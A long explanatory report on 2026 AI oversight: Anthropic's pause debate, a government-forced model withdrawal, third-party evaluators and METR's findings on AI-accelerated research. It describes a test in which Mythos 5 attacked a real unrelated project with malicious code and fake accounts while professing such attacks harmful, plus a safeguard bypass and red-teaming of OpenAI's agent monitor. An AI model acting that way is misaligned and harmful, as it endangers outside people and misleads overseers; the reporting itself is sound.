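On 18 November, twelve days before Amodei's announcement, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The statement gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the centre's newsletter. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree on what Anthropic should do instead.

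Some Anthropic staff have made similar complaints. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned in September and said neither was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

The February decision is the critics' best evidence. A commitment to stop matters most when a company has strong reasons not to stop, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment when competition had strengthened those reasons. The company has since paused more than once, which shows that it will accept some setbacks. But each time, it chose the length of the pause and decided when its safeguards were good enough to continue. If a company can revise a threshold under pressure, the public can learn from it what the company intends to do, but the company is not bound by it.

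Anthropic replies that a binding promise could do harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that Anthropic can improve its competitors by example. When new employees say they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often then take an interest in the practice. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

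Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, illustrates the argument with rough numbers. Suppose very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. If Anthropic stops, the chance is 60%. If it continues and has, say, a one-in-three chance of being first, the overall chance rises to about 67%, so on these figures stopping alone would be a mistake.

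The calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence does not speed up its competitors, but Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If the extra speed lowered everyone's chance of success by ten percentage points, to 70% for Anthropic and 50% for its competitors, the overall chance would be about 57%, and the world would be better off if Anthropic had stopped. With these numbers, staying in the race is better only if it lowers everyone's chances by less than about seven points, and nobody knows the true figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the trade is bad because Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and because its own safety standard is still far too low.

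The argument against one company stopping alone does not apply to a coordinated stop. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field. Amodei wants the government to have the power, under a defined procedure, to block releases and internal training runs that present an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, though he expects many contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would still prefer that the government make them, since a company has a stake in the answer.

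## Government testing and the withdrawal of two models in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up government testing of advanced AI models and called it voluntary. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The US government had therefore already blocked a release when Amodei asked for a defined procedure for doing so.

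### The executive order

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mainly about hacking. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

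Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Participating developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" receives it, and then choose those partners with the government. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14. More time helps testers find abilities that take skill to draw out, but it also delays access for people who would use the model to repair software.

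The order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump would have needed a new law or an existing legal power to create a licensing scheme, as Just Security, a legal website, pointed out. The order cited no such power, but ten days later the Commerce Department identified one in export law.

### How Anthropic lost its models

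On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to approved partners. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports differing accounts of the next day from the two sides. An official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable 5.

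The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In 2023, OpenAI had similarly blocked all of Italy because it could not pick out Italians' data.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department often sends these letters about chip sales to China and does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Bloomberg published this one four days later.

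Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for using the second power, but it describes a restriction on all foreigners regardless of country as unprecedented.

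Both powers apply only if letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A user abroad receives the model's answers but not its weights. The department had long treated remote use of software as a service outside export control, and said so in three opinions between 2009 and 2014. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by using its answers to train another model, a technique called distillation.

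Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this reply would succeed. Export rules let companies give foreigners in the United States a finished program without its source code, even though an expert could, with great effort, reconstruct that code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers should not count as an export just because they can be used for distillation.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. The department could then impose such controls again without a ruling on whether it has the power to do so.

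### The evidence for the withdrawal

The letter did not explain the danger, and the government published no risk assessment with it. Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report.

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Moussouris said the researchers had tested the model on publicly known flaws and on code in which they had deliberately planted flaws. They had not found new flaws in real software. She told Axios that they had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day.

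Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, attackers could still get the same capabilities elsewhere after the withdrawal. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

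The government's case is stronger if the bypass was a warning of worse ones. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5. Even a minor bypass shows that those safeguards can fail, and Anthropic had predicted that someone would eventually find a method that defeats them broadly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

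That argument applies only to Fable 5. The partners who used Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards by design, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5. Some of those partners were using it to defend their own systems. A supporter of the weak version of the precautionary principle could accept briefly suspending Fable 5 on incomplete evidence, but would have wanted officials to consider what defenders would lose.

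Officials also had an earlier chance to object. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and that none found a broad bypass. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

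Members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, what the decision was based on. According to S&P Global (2026), he replied that "it wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He also said the letter had not needed review by other departments. The EU court that decided *Pfizer* would have expected a scientific assessment before a precautionary ban. Kessler's answers leave open whether CAISI made one before the letter went out.

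### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for them, as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Fable 5 stayed offline while Anthropic worked with officials on a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

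Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models, staff to help its testers and computing power for its research, and to warn it promptly of serious bypasses. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models returned the next day, but at first only some earlier users of Mythos 5 regained access. According to the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

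CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new ones probably added little protection compared with the disruption of withdrawing the models. The promises of access may matter more, because they apply to future models.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

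Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. The administration cleared the model for general release on 8 July.

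OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and defenders (Fortune, 2026). The twelve-day preview still did less damage than the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5, since nobody had begun to rely on GPT-5.6. The preview also resembles the staged approval that the more permissive regulator gave Tidemark, but she had told the company how to pass her review, and the government published no test for GPT-5.6. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the government's system "almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quotes.

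Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished the AI review framework by their deadline of 1 August but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Large companies had read it but most open-source developers had not, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A small developer may therefore have to plan a release around rules that only its larger rivals know.

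Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In September the government handed over 132 pages, which disclosed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. It then agreed to produce more, but in November it refused to release key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

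Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the agency most. These risks do not explain why officials would withhold the steps of the procedure, the deadlines for a decision or the way to challenge a decision.

### Voluntary testing or a licence

In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, published on the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. He works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and makes the argument at more length in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government sets a secret standard, helps decide who gets a model early, and has cleared one model for general release after punishing another developer,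 though no single step created a licence. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he worries that a president could use the same power to favour friends, for instance by giving one political party's staff an advanced model before an election.

Some people on the right agree with this description. When Trump signed the order, one writer predicted that it would lead to compulsory approval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the same writer says that events proved the prediction correct.

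The order's denial is still formally accurate, because no rule requires a developer to submit a model and no penalty applies for skipping the framework. But an official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's path. A company that has seen Anthropic lose two models overnight will probably ask the administration before releasing a model. It then bears much of the burden of proof that a licence would impose, but without the published criteria, deadlines or right of appeal that come with a licence.

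In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the order sets up much of what a workable system needs but should have been mandatory. Her proposal is compatible with Conner's complaint, because he also wants the executive to be able to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. He wants Congress to grant that power by law, with public disclosure and court review.

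### What the testing institutes can do

CAISI has tested models before release by agreement with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and with other developers since May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work. Neither depends on developers' fees. A government can also give its testers classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. A private tester without that knowledge may not recognise that a model's answer gives an attacker a missing step.

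The institutes need developers' consent to test their models, so a company could withhold its most capable internal model or allow only a few days for a test. Neither institute can block a release itself. CAISI belongs to the department that stopped Fable 5, so American developers have a reason to take its findings seriously. The British institute lacks such backing when it tests an American model.

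Expertise is also scarce. Khan said that the Trump administration had not hired the experts it needed because it had dismissed the risks. It is also getting harder for outsiders to judge the quality of the American work. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

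The order gives the most important judgement to the NSA, which sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes using research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict work for outside clients, so they would not need money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

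### A test that reached a real target

Testing can also risk the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5's hacking abilities when the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

The testers had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and left its internet access on. Both choices can make a test more informative, since a filtered or offline model may fail at tasks it could otherwise complete. Together, they also allowed a model that could attack real systems to reach them. The maintainer bore part of the risk without knowing about the test or agreeing to it.

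The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a tester who had only asked about its values would have been misled. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

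Anthropic, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", also investigated. The public has two accounts, one from the organisation that ran the test and one from the company that built the model. In aviation, an investigator who neither built nor flew the plane normally examines an accident.

The precautionary principle applies to assessors too. Before a dangerous test, an institute could be required to show a second team that the model cannot reach outside systems. That would slow testing and make some tests less realistic, but a few days' delay is acceptable when the test could damage other people's software.

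### Who should do the assessing

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but that it is "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that measure what assessors intend to measure. Every potential assessor faces this problem. The proposals differ in who chooses the assessor and what happens after a bad result.

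| Assessor | Example | Power to stop a release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | The executive order's framework | None in the order, though the Commerce Department has used export controls | Finished in August, unpublished |
| Federally funded research centres | The Federation of American Scientists' proposal | Agencies would decide | A proposal from October |
| Licensed private verifiers | California's SB 813 | None, but certification would help a developer in court | A bill from the 2025–26 session |
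| Unlicensed evaluators | Anthropic's draft federal bill | The government would have to convince a court | Leaked in October, under revision |
| No required assessor | California's SB 53 | None | In force since January |

A government agency can use secret information and does not need to please the developer. But the James Madison Institute fears that an administration that controls whether a company can sell its product can demand concessions, and might move from asking about hacking to asking about a model's political output. Published criteria and an appeal to a court would reduce this danger, but the present framework offers the public neither.

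State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California in 2025. In its 2025 form, the bill would have the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would give a developer a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. These bodies could attract experts whom a government cannot afford to hire. But developers would choose which body certified them, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, and a lenient body would offer the same legal protection as a strict one. The attorney general would have to withdraw licences from lenient bodies often enough to deter the others. The legislative session ended on 30 November, and any bill that had not passed by then has lapsed.

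Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would not require evaluators to have a licence. New organisations could therefore start work quickly, but developers could hire incompetent ones. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick could probably not have met that standard in June. The standard protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it excludes much of what the precautionary principle is meant to cover, because a danger that nobody yet understands is hard to prove imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

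Of these, only SB 53 is already law. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety rules, report critical incidents to the state and describe any role outside evaluators had in assessing a new model. A company that used none can say so and release the model. Disclosure places little burden on companies and helps outsiders notice when a company weakens its own rules, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

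Congress could still override SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* explains that federal proposals to displace state AI laws often spare "generally applicable" ones, but SB 53 would probably not qualify because it singles out AI companies. A bipartisan draft from June would temporarily suspend some state AI laws and create federal rules, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If those rules left out SB 53's reporting duties, Californians would lose those disclosures before anyone had settled who should assess the models.

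## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

During 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, increasing access to the evidence behind Anthropic's safety claims. METR's staff first reviewed documents that Anthropic had written, and some of them worked at the company between August and October. They were studying the danger that AI might speed up AI research until new models arrive faster than people can learn to control them. Testing a model shortly before release does little to prevent this. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic decided how much of the supporting evidence the public could read.

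### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that assess the dangers of its own models. In the February 2026 report, it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model that could carry out a field's research by itself might, for example, invent weapons or build better AI systems faster than anyone could respond.

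In May, METR accepted this conclusion but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate replies to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that matters more in a small survey, where one answer out of 20, for example, is 5% of the result.

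METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had considered whether AI could take over research completely, but had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could take over.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

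Under the strong version of the precautionary principle, a developer whose evidence falls short may not release its product, even if the product would have turned out to be harmless. METR instead asked whether the conclusion was true and used whatever evidence it could find. That is a sensible way to estimate a risk, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether to release a model. The lack of public reports could count as evidence only after people had been using the model for a while.

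METR's review affected Anthropic's report. METR wrote one version of the review about the report as it had received it and another about the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and it advised readers to consult the first. The second, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of the model's research ability. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

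### The pledge and the terms

In his September essay calling for slower progress, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. Amodei called this the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees.

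According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to working with independent auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, the accord requires less than Amodei had promised, because a company can work with an evaluator without giving it access similar to an employee's.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR that access. Six METR employees now had company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the six employees publish, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

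Under a redaction right, Anthropic can remove the reasons for METR's conclusion, which makes the conclusion easier to dismiss and harder to correct if it is wrong. A veto would also let Anthropic stop the public from learning that METR had reached an unfavourable conclusion.

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets this standard because it is funded by donations. In August, METR's *Updates* reported that the organization had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. However, METR accepts access and free use of models from the companies it evaluates.

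Accenture, a consulting firm, fits the standard less well. In September, Anthropic named it its first embedded evaluator. Its job is to attack the newest models in search of weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A third-party assessor is supposed to be neither the developer nor a buyer, so Accenture meets that definition only in part, at best.

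Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, although it said in the same announcement that the money should come from a shared fund or a government. Neither kind of funding exists yet. The pollution experiment in Gujarat supports Anthropic's preference, since auditors reported more accurately when the factories they audited no longer chose or paid them.

### Eleven weeks of data and interviews

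METR's largest study of Anthropic began on 12 August, before Amodei's pledge, and ended on 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

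METR got better access than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models, along with internal measurements of training progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR did not ask to try those models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

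| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall rate of improvement, compared with the earlier period | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
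| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

The benchmark figures come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score for comparing models over time. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. A rate 1.9 times as high means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two years at its old pace.

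The 95% interval makes this result look more certain than it is. It allows for error in each model's score, but not for METR's choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume a distribution for the difficulty of the test questions. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well.

Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

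The unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) These newer models made it harder to argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old rate, as the public models alone could have suggested. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the finding.

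### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase. The 80% figure is a subjective judgement.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls in October, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this estimate little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day must still wait for the computers to run it, and the result may be useless.

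METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

A rival explanation is that Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI from the same new training method. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the same kind of index roughly doubled in speed in 2024. The cause was apparently large-scale reinforcement learning, which trained models to reason through problems. Nobody credited AI assistants, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's progress showed no such change until late 2025, when its speed also roughly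 doubled.

METR could accept much of this account of late 2025. The disagreement is about whether progress a year later came from new training methods or from AI letting Anthropic's researchers work faster. Benchmark scores alone can't settle it, because either cause could make scores rise faster. A better test would measure the gains from each cause separately. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress, meaning how much more it gets from the same computing power, but Anthropic redacted them, so readers can't use them to judge between the two explanations.

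### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November report. EconoTimes describes a narrower right in the October terms, covering certain sensitive findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR could say where it had relied on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included important intermediate measurements, the estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Readers can use the table to see which parts of the argument they have to take on trust, but not to check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

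The main reason Anthropic gave METR for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, also called the details commercially sensitive. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

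The safety reason deserves some weight. If the danger is that AI improves too quickly, publishing ways to speed it up would be counterproductive. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public.

A few trusted people, such as the board members and regulators Brundage and colleagues suggest, could read the full text without revealing anything to competitors. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions in exchange for getting the report, but wants Congress to demand the full version from Anthropic.

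Keeping secrets safe is a problem for evaluators too. Attackers stole a METR access key for public AI models earlier in 2026 and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. This is a reason for evaluators to work on a developer's own equipment, as the six METR employees now do, but it does not help decide what they should publish.

Anthropic also withdrew one part of the study midway, METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so the withdrawal is not evidence of a bad result. But the check would have been a useful test of Amodei's call to slow down and spend the time on safety, because researchers cannot use the same computing power for both purposes at once.

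METR disclosed that one member of its team had a conflict of interest. This person had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also warned that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Job prospects and future access can give evaluators a reason to be lenient even when they receive no fee.

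### The August report

METR's second publication on 5 November was about Anthropic's August Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR had read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

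Anthropic's public wording may still have been literally true. If progress has doubled, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. This uses METR's figures for October, and the speed-up from AI may have been smaller in August. METR objects to the impression the wording gave. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would not learn that Anthropic thought it might already have passed two.

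The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Under the version in force since July, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if two conditions hold, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
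- The increase is plausibly due to AI doing research, and not to more computing power or other resources.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, concluded from the November report that Anthropic had passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

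Anthropic had already told investors that week that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, and that it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The admission came five days after METR's reports, but Anthropic was already close to making it, so METR may have affected only the timing.

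Anthropic would have had to act sooner under the "cannot rule out" standard that it applied to Claude Opus 4. By August 2026, it had written privately that it could not rule out that AI had doubled the speed of its research. The acceleration threshold instead depends on what the company observes or expects, so Anthropic could acknowledge the possibility without saying that it had crossed the threshold.

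### Whether developers act on what evaluators find

METR's review in May led to corrections, and Anthropic changed its official position after METR's November reports. Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined the public record to find out how often developers respond to outside evaluators. Harvard's Belfer Center published their paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, on 18 November.

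The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Many were not criticisms that a developer could act on, so the researchers picked out 211 that identified a model or developer and described a possible safety hazard, as judged by developers' own published safety policies. They then looked for responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk.

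For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly described a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

This definition also excludes fixes that developers don't announce. A developer might retrain its model after an evaluator's warning but keep quiet about it, perhaps to avoid embarrassment or to keep attackers from learning about the flaw. It might also fix a problem before the evaluator publishes, and leave the evaluator to describe the repair. The study therefore shows how rarely companies respond in a way outsiders can trace. The share of warnings they ignored could be much lower than 86%.

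The difference greatly affects how much testing is worth. In the earlier example of a careful tester, a system was worth 8 if nobody tested it and 14.2 if the company dropped every system that failed. If the company acted on only 14% of failures, the share with a public response in the Belfer study, the value would be about 8.9. If it also quietly fixed half of the rest, it would act on 57% of failures, and the value would be about 11.5. A skilled evaluator adds little if the developer mostly ignores her, and nobody can tell from the present evidence which of these figures is closer to the truth.

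The researchers found documented policy influence for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action, so policymakers did not make up for companies' silence.

Outsiders may be unable to confirm a company's claim that it has fixed a problem. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. They reported several new weaknesses in October. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in actual use, but METR has not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny.

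### Evaluators and bank examiners

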